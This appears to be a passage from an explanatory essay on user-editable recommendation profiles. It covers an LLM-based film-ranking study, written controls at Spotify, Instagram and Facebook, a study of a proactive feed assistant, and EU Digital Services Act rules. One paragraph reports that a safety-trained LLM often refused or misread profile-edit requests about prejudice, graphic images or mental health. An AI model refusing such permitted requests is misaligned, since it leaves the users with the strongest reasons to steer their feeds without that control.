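When a user asks for less of a feature, films with that feature should become less likely to rank above films without it. With embedding similarity, they became more likely to. With an LLM that read the profile and scored each film, the chance fell, but by less than three percentage points, so someone who asked for fewer films in which a dog dies would still see almost as many.

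The LLM often lacked the facts it needed because it had only each film's title and a short description. Telling it which films had the feature made requests for less of that feature about six times as effective overall and ten times for content warnings. The LLM was small (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters), so a current model would need less of this help, at least with famous films. A service with reliable labels can also remove the films that have the feature, which works better than any LLM score for someone who wants none of them.

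Rewriting the whole profile worked better here than adding a sentence, the reverse of Spotify's result. The difference may come from the ranking method. An LLM that reads "loves war films" followed by "does not want war films" has to resolve a contradiction that a rewrite would remove. A builder should test both approaches with the ranker the service uses.

Safety training also interfered with profile editing. When Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues asked the LLM to edit profiles, it often refused or misinterpreted requests about prejudice, graphic images or mental health, so they left 53 content warnings out of the main results. People who want to avoid these subjects may have the strongest reasons to steer their recommendations. A filter based on labels would not depend on whether the LLM refuses to discuss them.

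### Controls in current products

Large services now offer written controls of this kind. Spotify announced that listeners would be able to see and shape their Taste Profile, starting with a test among paying subscribers in New Zealand. They can flag mistakes or ask for more or less of something. According to Spotify's help page *Taste Profile*, the feature is still in beta and available only to paying adults on mobile. The profile and home screen change within a few minutes of a request. But Taste Profile cannot apply rules such as "always show" or "never show", so it cannot strictly enforce a request like "no electronic music".

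Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, began with short videos in December 2025 and expanded to the whole app in June 2026 (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. Posts recommended because of one of these interests carry a label such as "From Running". Users can tap the label to see more posts about running or to change the interest.

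The label combines an explanation with a control, which is a good design if the explanation names a real cause of the recommendation. Someone who is tired of running can use the control as soon as she sees the reason. But tapping the label can also take her to more running posts, so it could just as well strengthen an interest in running.

Facebook also has a Your Algorithm feature. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that users can now add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Meta's *User Control* also lists alternatives to the main ranking, including a Facebook tab for friends' updates and custom feeds on Threads about topics or people that users choose.

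### Whether people use controls to broaden or to narrow

Asking for more of a genre can broaden or narrow someone's recommendations, depending on what they already get. Suppose Tom's recommendations are 70 per cent rock, 20 per cent jazz and 10 per cent classical, which has an entropy of 0.80. If he asks for more jazz and the mix becomes 60, 30 and 10, entropy rises to 0.90. If he asks for more rock and the mix becomes 80, 13 and 7, it falls to 0.63. A service that logs each request with the recommendations before and after it can therefore find out whether people more often use requests to broaden or narrow what they get.

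Instagram's announcement gives no figures on this. Its stated aim is to make recommendations feel "even more tailored to you", not more varied. Fazelnia and colleagues note that Spotify's profiles are too new to have settled patterns of use or long-term measures of their value to users.

Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes a button that reduces a playlist's influence on recommendations. Spotify added it after complaints from people who played music to sleep or exercise, put on songs for their children or shared an account. These complaints suggest that people want a profile that describes them correctly. The button removes part of the listening history, but it could still broaden the recommendations. If lullabies make up half of Tom's plays, excluding them leaves more room for jazz.

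People may also ignore the controls. Social Media Today predicted that most Instagram users wouldn't use Your Algorithm, even though they say they want more control, because the same thing had happened with many earlier settings. That is a journalist's judgement, but a laboratory study suggests one reason it could be right.

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied people who are bored with their feed but can't name what they want instead. In the initial interviews with twelve people, one said she would open the search bar and "just stare at it". Xie and Qi, who work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, built an assistant that starts the conversation. It describes the feed ("about 75% food and fashion"), offers three or four clickable directions, asks at most one further question and then replaces 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh.

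A study of the assistant had 28 participants, whose feeds initially drew about 80 per cent of their posts from two categories. Everyone used a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Half then used the assistant, and the other half used a chat panel with the same LLM that only replied once they had started a conversation.

| | Categories browsed in 15 minutes | Share of neglected categories browsed |
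|---|---|---|
| Plain feed | 2.8 | 8% |
| Feed with search | 4.6 | 23% |
| Chat that waits for the user | 4.1 | 19% |
| Assistant that starts | 7.4 | 49% |

People's behaviour clearly changed, and they felt no less in control when the assistant spoke first. They also spent about twice as long looking at each new post as at each original one. When the chat waited for them to start, half the participants (seven) hadn't opened it after five minutes. Four of them said they didn't know what to say, and the other three hadn't noticed the icon.

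The study shows that people can use a control to broaden what they see if a system offers them directions, but not that they usually would. The researchers deliberately made the feeds repetitive and told participants to use the tools if they wanted something different. A click also changed the feed directly, so some of the extra categories would have appeared on screen whatever participants felt about them. Fifteen minutes is too short to tell whether the new interests last, and the extra exploration in Liang and Willemsen's trial faded.

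A service could borrow the idea without constantly interrupting people. Nine of the twelve interviewees preferred an assistant that comments after several minutes of browsing, and found comments after every refresh intrusive. Ines's service could wait until her exposure had narrowed for a month, then offer buttons for "fewer heists", "more Japanese dramas" and "something new". It should also offer "more heists", since she may not want more variety.

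### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. They must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options for changing them. The article doesn't require a separate explanation for each recommendation. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, is a public explanation at this general level, describing how several models together select and rank the posts that Facebook suggests.

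Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's preferences or behaviour. That covers behavioural embeddings as well as written profiles, so a platform could not comply by deleting only the written profiles.

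Both articles cover services that publish their users' material, such as Instagram and Facebook. They probably don't cover a film service that shows only its own licensed catalogue, like the one Ines uses.

A version without profiling isn't necessarily more varied, because it might show everyone the same popular items. It does give auditors a group of real users without personalised recommendations, but those users chose to switch, so, like the MovieLens groups, they may already have differed from everyone else.
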